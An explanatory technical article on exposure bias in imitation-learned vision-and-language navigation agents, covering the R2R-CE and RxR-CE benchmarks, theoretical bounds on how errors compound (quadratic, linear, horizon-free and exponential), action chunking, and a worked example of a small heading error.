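# Exposure bias in imitation-learned navigation agents: how small deviations compound into failure

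## What exposure bias is and how navigation agents are trained

Exposure bias is a mismatch between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it runs. In training, the model predicts each step of a correct sequence from the correct steps before it. At run time, it must continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. For an agent that learns to move through buildings by copying an expert's routes, one badly timed turn can cause this problem. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical instruction: go down the hall, turn left at the wooden desk, carry on to the kitchen and stop by the kettle. Suppose the agent turns left slightly before the desk. Its camera now shows a blank wall and the edge of a door frame, whereas the expert's would have shown the way to the kitchen. The training data include the right actions for the hall,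 the desk and the kitchen, but no example starts from this spot at this angle.

An agent in a place the training data don't cover must still choose an action. Moving forward is usually a fair guess, since forward moves make up 68 per cent of the actions on the training routes that Krantz and colleagues used (left and right turns make up 15 per cent each, and stopping 2 per cent). In this case, though, it takes the agent further from the places the data cover.

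The expert in this example is a program that computes the shortest walkable path along the route that the instruction describes; elsewhere it may be a person steering by hand. The agent's state is its true position and heading in the building. The agent does not receive that information. At each step it gets an observation, which is the current camera image, and it keeps a visual history, the images and actions of the steps so far. The policy is the trained function that turns all this into a next action. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in *MOON* (2026), a study of how navigation agents recover from errors,

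$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, o_t, H_t), \qquad H_t = \{(o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_{t-1},a_{t-1})\}$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the image at step $t$, $H_t$ the history and $\theta$ the adjustable weights of the network. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action. At test time agents usually take the most probable one.

### Teacher forcing and the mismatch it leaves

The standard way to train such a policy is teacher forcing. As *Are You Looking?* (2019) describes it for navigation, the agent visits each point of the true route in order, and the label at each point is the action that leads to the next. Whatever the policy would have chosen, training moves the agent along the expert's route. With an asterisk on everything that comes from the expert, the loss for one route is

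$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid I, o^*_t, H^*_t)$$

A step adds about 0.11 to this sum if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the total over all expert routes. Long runs of forward steps can dominate the total, so Krantz and colleagues multiply the loss by 3.2 at steps where the expert's action changes.

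The asterisks on $o^*_t$ and $H^*_t$ are where the trouble lies. At run time both the image and the history result from what the policy itself did earlier. Write $d_E$ for the distribution of images and histories along expert routes, and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ for the distribution that the policy produces when it acts alone. Then

$$\text{training minimises} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(o,H)\sim d_E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid I,o,H)\big], \qquad \text{but the agent acts on} \quad (o,H)\sim d_{\pi_\theta}$$

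Exposure bias is the difference between $d_E$, the distribution of states the expert visits, and $d_{\pi_\theta}$, the distribution the learned policy visits. A low training loss is evidence only of how well the policy imitates the expert on states from $d_E$, so two policies can match the expert equally well on its own routes and still behave quite differently a metre off those routes.

The policy's own actions change the inputs it receives, so $d_{\pi_\theta}$ changes whenever training updates the weights, while the set of expert routes stays fixed. This differs from the ordinary case of unfamiliar data, where something outside the model changes the inputs, as when an image classifier receives photographs from a new camera. The difference from the expert data can also lie in the agent's history, even when its current view is familiar. An agent that has wandered off and come back may stand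 exactly where the expert stood and see the same image, but have a history that no expert route contains.

Unfamiliar buildings are a separate problem from exposure bias. An agent that has followed the route without error can still make a mistake in a kitchen it has never seen. Most benchmark scores combine the two effects.

### Where the terms come from

The term "exposure bias" comes from text generation. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) worked on networks that produce a sentence one word at a time. In training, such a network receives the true previous word, but in use it receives the word it has just produced, so an early mistake can put it in a part of its state space that it never reached in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, chooses at random whether the network receives the true previous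 word or its own, and makes its own more likely as training goes on. Later that year, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the discrepancy "exposure bias" because the model has been exposed to the training data but not to its own predictions.

Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already seen this problem, and Ranzato and colleagues credited Ross and colleagues (2011) with a version of the remedy for imitation learning, the algorithm DAgger. Researchers in robotics and imitation learning generally call the problem covariate shift, a statistical term meaning that the distribution of the inputs (the covariates) changes between training and use while the correct output for any given input stays the same. For a navigation agent, the two terms mean nearly the same thing, though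 "exposure bias" emphasizes the model's own past outputs and "covariate shift" emphasizes the states it reaches.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which introduced the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset of written walking directions, brought the two lines of work together. It criticised teacher forcing for causing a "changing input distribution between training and testing", and compared it with student forcing, in which the agent samples its own actions during training and the label is always the next action on the shortest path from its current position to the goal. The paper described student forcing as equivalent both to an online form of DAgger and to scheduled sampling that always uses the model's own output. Student forcing raised the success rate from 27.1 to 38.6 per cent in buildings seen during training, but only from 19.6 to 21.8 per cent in unfamiliar ones, an early sign that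 exposure bias was not the only thing limiting these agents.

Others soon described the same weakness in their own agents. In *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018) observed that an agent that only clones demonstrations has a limited ability to recover from wrong actions in new environments. Ke, Li and colleagues (2019) used the term "exposure bias" in *Tactical Rewind* and added that the original instruction no longer applies once the agent has left the correct path. For example, "turn left at the desk" is little help to an agent in a room without the desk.

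### The navigation task

Most of the evidence on navigation agents in the following sections comes from one task, vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments, which Krantz and colleagues defined in 2020. The agent must reach the place described by a written instruction, in a 3D reconstruction of a real building. The buildings come from Matterport3D, a collection of 90 scanned interiors, and the agent moves through them in Habitat, a simulator for training agents that see and act. The simulator was designed partly for speed, and *Habitat* (2019) reports several thousand images per second from a single process on these scenes, and over 10,000 with several processes on one graphics processor. Researchers studying exposure bias can therefore let a policy run thousands of complete episodes and inspect where it goes.

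The agent represents a small wheeled robot with a single forward-facing camera. The camera has a 90-degree horizontal field of view and records colour and depth, although many recent policies use colour alone. The agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, or stop. A right-angled turn therefore takes six actions. The phrase "turn left and enter the hallway" does not specify how many turn actions to take, so the agent has to keep turning until the hallway comes into view. It has no map and no reading of its position or heading.

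Krantz and colleagues built the task from the R2R routes. In the original dataset, an agent jumps between fixed viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart on average and completes a route in 4 to 6 hops. A converted route takes 55.88 actions on average. Krantz and colleagues expected these longer sequences to amplify exposure bias because each action is an opportunity for error. Only 77 per cent of the original routes were walkable in the reconstructed buildings, as holes in the 3D mesh or displaced chairs blocked the rest.

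### Benchmarks and measures

Two benchmarks use this simulator. R2R-CE is the converted R2R dataset, and RxR-CE derives from *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a larger collection of 126,000 spoken and transcribed instructions. The settings below follow *ETPNav* (2023), *Lookahead Exploration with Neural Radiance Representation for Continuous Vision-Language Navigation* (2024) and *ETP-R1* (2025).

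| | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | English, Hindi, Telugu |
| Average instruction | 32 words | 120 words |
| Average reference route | 9.89 m | 15.23 m |
| Shape of route | shortest path to the goal | often indirect |
| Size of one turn | 15° | 30° |
| Horizontal view | 90° | 79° |
| Radius of the agent's body | 0.10 m | 0.18 m |
| On touching an obstacle | slides along it | stops |

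Some of these differences change the effect of small errors. An R2R-CE agent that clips a door frame slides past it, while an RxR-CE agent with the same heading error may stay stuck there. Route shape also matters. Ku and colleagues deliberately chose indirect routes so that an agent could not do well just by heading for the goal. Of their routes, 44.5 per cent are not the shortest path, and on average a route is 27.4 per cent longer than the shortest one.

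Both benchmarks split their episodes by building. Val-unseen, the set that papers report most often, contains only buildings absent from training. In R2R, it has 11 buildings, while the training set has 61. However, Krantz and colleagues followed what they call common practice and used val-unseen scores to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the reported figures somewhat.

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a set distance of the goal, typically 3 metres according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). The agent must issue the stop action itself. Anderson, Chang and colleagues recommended this rule in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) because an agent should not get credit for happening to pass a goal it does not recognise. They also recommended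 measuring distance along the shortest walkable path, since an agent can be half a metre from the goal but on the other side of a wall. For scale, an agent that picks actions at random succeeds in about 3 per cent of val-unseen episodes in R2R-CE, and people succeeded in 86.4 per cent of test episodes in the original R2R.

SPL, or success weighted by path length, was the same group's proposal for a single summary score:

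$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all episodes of}\;\; S \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

For each episode, $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, as does an agent that takes the shortest path and succeeds half the time.

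These measures give only a coarse picture of drift. If an agent leaves a 10-metre route, comes back and arrives after 14 metres, the episode counts as a full success and contributes 0.71 to SPL. If the agent never comes back, the episode contributes nothing, just as if the agent had stopped too soon on the correct path. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL also ignores turning on the spot, and warns against comparing SPL across datasets whose routes differ in length. Oracle success rate counts every episode in which the agent came within the success distance at any moment, which helps to separate failures to stop from failures to arrive. For RxR-CE, where fidelity to the route matters more, *ETP-R1* focuses on normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which scores how closely the agent's path follows the reference path, and on SDTW, which gives that score only to successful episodes.

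None of these marks when things went wrong, so researchers set a threshold. In *MOON*, a deviation begins when the agent's walking distance to the nearest point of the reference route first exceeds 2 metres. The simulator can compute that distance at every step, but the agent cannot because it does not have the route.

### Policies then and now

Some training uses reinforcement learning instead of copying. The policy chooses its own actions and receives a numerical reward, for example for each metre of progress towards the goal and for stopping in the right place. Training then makes the actions that led to higher reward more probable.

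Policies have changed considerably since the task began. Those of Krantz and colleagues were recurrent networks, which compress everything the agent has seen into one vector of numbers, update it after each image and output one action. The best of them succeeded in 32 per cent of val-unseen episodes. Current policies build on vision-language models, large networks already trained on large amounts of images and text. *MOON* examined four of these policies (NaVIDA, NaVILA, StreamVLN and Uni-NaVid), which store their visual history in three different ways. They output actions in chunks, so the agent makes several moves before the policy chooses again. A route then takes fewer decisions, but a wrong decision can carry the agent further before the next one can correct it.

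Although models have improved, *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing methods still struggle to recover once they have left the route. It attributes part of the difficulty to agents treating off-route images as evidence of progress through the instruction.

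## Estimating how fast errors compound over a route

Measuring how often a policy errs on expert routes is easy. One holds back some demonstrations, gives the policy each image and history in them, and counts how often its action differs from the expert's. Using that error rate to predict how a rollout will go is harder. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that steers a car in a video game from screen images. The car left the track several times a lap no matter how much data the policy learned from. Overfitting was not the cause, because the policy's errors on held-out images were close to its errors in training.

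Theorists have shown that error can grow with the square of the route length, in proportion to it, exponentially, or not at all. The rate depends on the kind of actions, how much a mistake harms performance, and which states the demonstrations cover.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a route takes $T$ decisions. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step $t$ when the expert has chosen every action up to then, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the route. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. For navigation, a natural choice is 1 for a step spent off the route and 0 for any other. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a run under the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

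$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

The argument follows a run up to its first mistake. Until then the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert could have reached, and $e_t$ applies. The first mistake therefore falls on step $t$ with probability at most $e_t$. After it, the error rate on expert states is no guide to the policy's behaviour, so the worst case is a cost of 1 on that step and every later one. Adding up over all the steps where the first mistake could fall gives

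$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps it can affect. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle expression is $eT(T+1)/2$, roughly half the bound.

Some tasks reach the full bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, cite an example with

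$$J(\pi) = (1-eT)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

A fork at the start of a route produces this cost. Suppose the policy takes the wrong branch with probability $eT$ and makes no other mistake on the expert's states. Every step on the wrong branch costs 1, and the policy can never get back. Its error rate averaged over the route is still $e$. The run costs the same as the expert's with probability $1-eT$, and costs $T$ otherwise.

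Ross and colleagues also cite an older example from sequence prediction, in which the expected number of wrong outputs is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac{1}{2}$$

This happens when there are two possible outputs and each depends on the one before. A wrong output makes the later ones wrong until a second error flips the sequence back. With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 56$, the formula gives 11.4 wrong outputs, compared with 0.56 if the outputs were independent.

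The quadratic bound is only an upper limit and is often loose. A run's total cost cannot exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only when $e$ is below $1/T$, or about 1.8 per cent for a 56-step route.

### When one mistake costs only a few steps

An agent can undo most wrong turns in a building. Ross and colleagues account for this with a quantity $u$, the largest amount by which a single wrong action can raise the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let $e'$ be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert on the states that the policy itself visits. Then

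$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,e'$$

The proof compares a series of runs in which the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. At $t = 0$ the expert controls the whole run, and at $t = T$ the policy does. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, in which case it adds at most $u$. There are $T$ such moves, and each adds at most $ue'$ on average.

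If the expert can return to a normal course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the excess cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a wrong action can spoil everything that follows, as when a robot falls down a staircase, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The first case usually applies in simulated buildings, where a planner can reverse a wrong 15-degree turn with a single action.

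The linear bound depends on $e'$, the error rate on states the policy visits, which held-out expert routes do not measure. Teacher forcing keeps $e$ low but does not control $e'$. DAgger controls $e'$ by training on labels for the states the policy visits.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give a version for policies that only clone. Suppose that the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own states is then at most $Ce$, and the excess cost is at most

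$$\min\,(T\,C\,u\,e,\;\; T^2 e)$$

So a cloned policy's errors grow linearly only if each mistake does limited harm and the expert data already cover the states those mistakes lead to. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real applications meet the second condition at least loosely. Demonstrations by people who drift a little and correct themselves may meet it, but those from a shortest-path planner do not, because they never include states such as being half a metre off the route and facing a wall. For such states $C$ is infinite, and only the quadratic term remains.

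Spencer and colleagues also reran popular imitation benchmarks and found that plain cloning performed well on them. They consider these benchmarks too simple to reproduce the compounding errors seen in robotics, so good cloning results on them are weak evidence that errors won't compound elsewhere.

Bagnell suggests reading $T$ in these bounds as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can have consequences. If an agent usually returns to the route within ten steps, a mistake affects about ten steps, whether the route is 56 steps long or 200.

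### A worked example with two states

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any measured agent. Suppose that each decision has a 1 per cent chance of taking the agent off its route, independently of the others. The probability of a run with no mistakes is

$$(1-e)^T$$

This is 95 per cent for 5 decisions, about the number of hops in an original R2R route, and 57 per cent for 56 decisions, the length of an average R2R-CE route.

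To include recovery, let the agent be in one of two states, on the route or off it. At each step an agent on the route leaves it with probability $e$, and an agent off the route returns with probability $r$. If $q_t$ is the probability of being off the route after $t$ steps, and $q_0 = 0$, then

$$q_t = (1-q_{t-1})\,e + q_{t-1}(1-r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left[1-(1-e-r)^t\right]$$

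Summing $q_t$ gives the expected number of steps spent off the route:

$$N = \frac{e}{e+r}\left[T-\frac{(1-e-r)\left(1-(1-e-r)^T\right)}{e+r}\right]$$

| Chance of leaving, $e$ | Chance of return, $r$ | Off-route steps, $T=56$ | On route at step 56 | Off-route steps, $T=112$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 13.4 | 57% | 45.1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 7.3 | 76% | 26.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 6.8 | 84% | 16.1 |
| 1% | 10% | 4.4 | 91% | 9.4 |

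Without recovery, doubling the length of the route multiplies the off-route steps by 3.4, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth would give. With a 10 per cent chance of recovery per step, the factor is 2.2, close to the two that linear growth would give. That chance of recovery also reduces off-route steps more than halving the error rate does. Without recovery, a policy would have to leave the route on only about 0.29 per cent of its decisions to get down to 4.4 off-route steps.

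Success on these benchmarks depends on where the agent stops, so the step 56 column is the table's closest approximation to a success rate. Recovery raises that figure from 57 to 91 per cent, even though the share of runs without a mistake is unchanged.

For a real agent, the measured rate of disagreement with the expert is a poor estimate of $e$, because not every disagreement takes the agent off the route. An agent that turns one step later than the expert disagrees with it once or twice but stays close to the route. If a policy disagreed on 10 per cent of steps and every disagreement were fatal, only 0.3 per cent of its 56-step runs would survive. A policy with that rate of disagreement and a respectable success rate must therefore be making mostly harmless or reversible mistakes. Counting departures from the route and returns to it in rollouts gives better estimates of $e$ and $r$.

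The model also leaves out the agent's visual history, which may make an agent that has returned from a detour more likely to err than one that never left the route. The chance of returning probably falls as the agent gets further from the route. Both effects would make the real figures worse than those in the table.

### Why cloning need not get worse with route length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the view that cloning is inherently worse on long tasks. They study policies trained with the logarithmic loss, or log-loss, the same loss that teacher forcing minimises. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of possible policies, using $n$ expert routes, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

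$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of steps, $T$, does not appear explicitly in the bound. If the agent receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $R$ is 1 and the bound is the same for a route of 5 steps as for one of 500. If the agent can receive a reward of up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. In both cases, the earlier analysis, for training that counts mismatched actions, gives a bound with an additional factor of $T$.

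The result depends on several conditions:

- The set of possible policies must contain the expert. Theorists call this realisability.
- The policy must share its weights across steps, as nearly all neural policies do. With a separate network for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the additional factor returns.
- The expert must be deterministic. For a randomised expert the shortfall generally shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of routes, and a task with a reward at every step may again need a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$.
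- The demonstrations must come from the same environment as the test runs.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the two results start from different quantities. Let $p$ be the share of expert routes on which the policy would disagree with the expert at least once, which lies between $e$ and $Te$. A run can lose at most $R$ after the first disagreement, so the expected shortfall is at most $Rp$. Ross and Bagnell take $e$ as given and allow $p$ to be as large as $Te$, which gives a bound of $T^2e$ when $R = T$. Foster and colleagues start from the number of demonstrations and prove that log-loss training reduces $p$ at a rate that does not depend on route length.

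Log-loss has this effect because its sum over a route is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits the policy to complete routes, whereas counting mistakes fits it to isolated steps. The chance of at least one disagreement is the same along the expert's runs as along the policy's own, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues use this symmetry to pass from the expert's states to the policy's without introducing a factor of $T$.

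In the worked example, a 1 per cent error rate over 56 independent decisions gives $p = 0.43$. The theorem limits how large $p$ can be after training on a given number of demonstrations, but it does not make the consequences less severe if a trained policy really has that value of $p$.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using tasks of different lengths. When they scaled the total reward to a fixed range, the gap between the agent and the expert depended on the number of demonstrations and hardly at all on task length. In the Atari game, the gap shrank slightly as the task got longer. In simplified tests on text generation, performance was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clean.

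Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on what interactive methods such as DAgger can add. In a task they construct with two states and two actions, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times $T/n$ when every step carries a reward, even if it queries the expert during training. Under these conditions, interaction therefore cannot improve the dependence on $T$ in general. They note that it may still help in practice, for example when the policy class does not contain the expert.

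### Continuous actions and exponential growth

All these bounds count disagreements, which works for discrete actions such as "turn left" and "move forward". But when an action is a pair of numbers, such as a speed and a turning rate, a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the expert's values. Almost every step then counts as a disagreement, so $e$ is close to 1 and the bounds are uninformative. A useful error has to be a distance between actions, and the task is then to estimate how far apart two runs end up when their actions differ slightly.

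Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the distance can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. Their systems are exponentially stable, which means that the effect of a disturbance dies away at a geometric rate. In the form used by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, two runs with states $x_t, x'_t$ and actions $u_t, u'_t$ must satisfy

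$$\|x_t-x'_t\| \le K\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\| + K\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

for some $K \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Simchowitz and colleagues assume stability both for the system left to itself and for the system under the expert's control. There are still families of tasks on which every smooth, deterministic imitator that responds only to the current state has an execution error exponentially larger, in $T$, than the best achievable error on the expert's states. The result covers any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, so a different training loss does not escape it.

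The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner is controlling.

A one-dimensional example, simpler than theirs, shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be the agent's distance from a line that the expert always follows exactly, and let $u$ be the steering:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad b = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

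The expert steers $u = -0.5x$ if $b$ is $+1$ and $u = +0.5x$ if $b$ is $-1$. Each expert multiplies a deviation by 0.6 per step in its own system, but would multiply it by 1.6 in the other. Every demonstration has $x = 0$ and $u = 0$, so an imitator cannot learn $b$ from the data. To shrink deviations, an imitator that steers $u = gx$ needs $g$ between $-2.1$ and $-0.1$ in the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no value works for both. The safest choice, $g = 0$, lets a deviation grow by 10 per cent per step, which turns 1 millimetre into 21 centimetres over 56 steps.

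This toy system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in this setting exponential error can be unavoidable for any method that learns without further interaction, whatever policy it uses. They also construct a stable case, where deviations fade by themselves. Doing nothing would be safe there, but it would fail to copy the expert's actions. A smooth policy that copies those actions closely must also respond to nearby states, and its response destabilises at least one of the two systems in the construction.

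Spreading out the demonstrations can limit compounding. In the toy example, a single demonstration that starts 10 centimetres from the line would show which way the expert steers to get back, and so reveal $b$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the expert's routes have a sufficiently spread probability density and the expert stabilises the system, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning, even where the system is unstable without the expert.

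Zhang and colleagues show how to collect such data deliberately. They add random noise to the expert's actions during execution, so the expert must keep correcting small disturbances, and they train on the expert's actions in the resulting states. In their theory, noise of a fixed size in all directions is enough, and the expert doesn't need to be queried repeatedly. On a simulated running robot, this method performed about as well as more elaborate iterative ones, and on a simulated humanoid the iterative methods were sometimes worse.

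The other way to avoid the lower bound for stable systems is to use a richer class of policies, since the bound does not cover policies that change abruptly, use memory, or randomise by an amount that depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues ran several policies on their hard example. Plain cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better, especially when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Sending no steering gave larger errors at first but smaller errors by the end than any learned policy, because the system was stable by itself.

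### Executing actions in groups

With action chunking, as in recent navigation policies, the agent makes several moves for each decision. How much this reduces compounding depends on how reliably the agent predicts a whole chunk compared with a single action. A 56-step route takes 14 decisions in chunks of four. If each chunk had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, 87 per cent of runs would have no mistake. But if each action inside a chunk still had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the figure would be 57 per cent, as before.

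Zhang and colleagues prove that executing actions in chunks can also prevent exponential error growth, if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough. A policy that observes every step reacts to its own errors at every step, and in a continuous system slightly wrong reactions can compound. Within a chunk the policy doesn't react, so earlier deviations fade in a stable system. Without that stability the guarantee doesn't hold, and Zhang and colleagues use noise in the demonstrations instead.

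Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, arrive at a more surprising explanation. They consider deterministic systems and policies in which no difference in the input produces a larger difference in the output. Suppose that the agent is a distance $d$ from where the expert would be. Its next action can then differ from the expert's by up to $d$, and the next state inherits both the old deviation and the new difference, so the deviation can double. Over $T$ steps the growth can reach $2^T$. With chunks of $k$ actions, all $k$ depend on the state at the start of the chunk, so each adds at most $d$ and the deviation after the chunk is at most $(k+1)d$. Over the whole route the factor is

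$$(k+1)^{T/k}$$

For 56 steps, $2^T$ is about $7 \times 10^{16}$, while chunks of eight give $9^7$, or about 4.8 million. The first figure is about 15 billion times the second, though both are worst cases and far too large to be forecasts.

The same bound holds for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on the observation from $k$ steps earlier. Such a policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, but its benefit comes from the older observation, made when less error had accumulated and the state was closer to the training data.

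Lazzati and colleagues compared the three kinds of policy on robot-arm tasks learned from human demonstrations, using the best chunk length and the best delay:

| Success rate, % | One action from the current image | Chunks | Single actions from a delayed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
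| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

Delayed policies did about as well as chunking on the Libero benchmark but recovered only part of its gain on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an ensemble-like effect. A chunking policy learns to predict an action from the current image, the previous one, and earlier ones, so it acts like several predictors that compensate for one another's errors. When they used the same trained network to produce one action at a time with a randomly varying delay, its success on Tool Hang rose to 71.8 per cent.

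Some of the improvement comes from reproducing pauses in human demonstrations rather than from reducing compounding errors. A demonstrator may pause when the gripper reaches a drawer handle, for instance, and a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the pause has lasted. Chunked and delayed policies can reproduce it. Shortest-path planners don't produce such pauses, so we shouldn't expect this gain in navigation agents trained on planner routes.

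### Which results fit which agent

An agent that picks among four discrete actions can match the expert's actions exactly. The quadratic bound holds for this agent whatever the geometry of the building, and the exponential results do not apply. If the simulator executes every action exactly, the agent stays on the expert's path and starts to drift only when it chooses a different action.

Because position is continuous, an agent that has taken one action different from the expert's is unlikely to return to exactly a point and heading that the expert occupied. Strictly speaking, the expert's data therefore cover none of the agent's later states. Whether errors then grow closer to linearly or quadratically depends on how well the network generalises to views that are similar but not identical to familiar ones. Neither a theoretical bound nor the error rate on expert routes is enough to determine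 this.

Such an agent meets the horizon-free result's conditions on loss and weight sharing, but realisability is doubtful because the planner uses the map and the agent's exact position, neither of which the policy receives. Where two situations look alike to the policy but call for different actions, some error remains however large the network. Spencer and colleagues list partial observability among the reasons that a minimum error rate, and with it quadratic compounding, can be unavoidable without further access to the expert. Val-unseen episodes also break the condition that training and test share an environment. One could treat the building as part of the random starting conditions, but the 61 training buildings would then be a much smaller independent sample than the thousands of routes in them.

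Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, come closest to combining discrete actions with continuous motion. They analyse cloning with log-loss when the learner rounds continuous expert actions to a finite set, as robot policies built on language models often do. The rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition. Their theorem suits a robot whose velocity commands become discrete tokens. It is less relevant to R2R-CE, where the expert and the agent use the same four actions, so there is no rounding error.

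The analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues covers robots that output continuous velocities, whose errors can grow exponentially but will not necessarily do so. The chunking theorem requires a stability that such a robot's own motion does not provide. A heading error of 15 degrees does not fade by itself, and it moves the robot about 26 centimetres sideways for every metre travelled until something corrects it. Spread-out or noisy demonstrations are therefore a better-supported protection than chunking, since they require only that the expert can correct a disturbance.

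Errors compound more slowly with waypoints if a separate controller tracks them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fast low-level controller makes the path from commanded to actual position stable, which chunking requires. For a system that moves almost exactly to each commanded position, Lazzati and colleagues find error growth of order $T^2$ for ordinary policies and $T^2/k$ for chunked or delayed ones. However, the controller only removes errors in reaching the waypoint, so if the policy places the waypoint in the wrong doorway, the robot will still go there.

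Chunking and delay also require the policy to predict the expert's next several actions from an old image. This is easy in a straight hall. But a chunk of eight forward moves covers 2 metres, and if the desk that marks the turn comes into view only after the first metre, the policy must predict the later actions from an image that doesn't show the desk.

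## Tracing how a small deviation changes what the agent sees and does

The earlier instruction was to go down the hall, turn left at the wooden desk and carry on to the kitchen. Suppose the desk is 4 metres ahead of the agent and 1.5 metres to the right of the route, and the agent makes one extra left turn before it sets off, so that it faces 15 degrees to the left of the route. It would have the same error if it needed six right-turn actions to enter the hall but stopped after five.

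### From one wrong turn to a failed episode

The agent hasn't moved yet, so it is still on the route, but its view has already changed. Everything in the image has shifted to the right by 15 degrees, a sixth of the camera's field of view. The agent loses sight of the desk after four forward steps, with the desk still 3 metres further along the hall, whereas the correct heading would have kept it in frame for ten steps, or 2.5 metres.

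The error moves the agent about 26 centimetres sideways for every metre travelled ($\sin 15^\circ \approx 0.26$), so on a straight, open route the offset grows slowly. The agent would have to travel 7.7 metres, or 31 forward steps, without correcting itself to pass the 2-metre threshold that *MOON* uses. The average R2R-CE route is 9.89 metres long, so many episodes would be nearly over by then.

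A doorway leaves much less room for error. If it is 0.9 metres wide, an R2R-CE agent with a radius of 0.10 metres has 0.35 metres to spare on each side when centred, and a 15-degree error uses that up in 1.35 metres of travel. An RxR-CE agent is wider and turns 30 degrees at a time, so one extra turn makes it hit the frame after 0.54 metres, just over two forward steps. If the centres of two doorways are a metre apart, the 15-degree error puts the agent in front of the wrong one after 3.9 metres.

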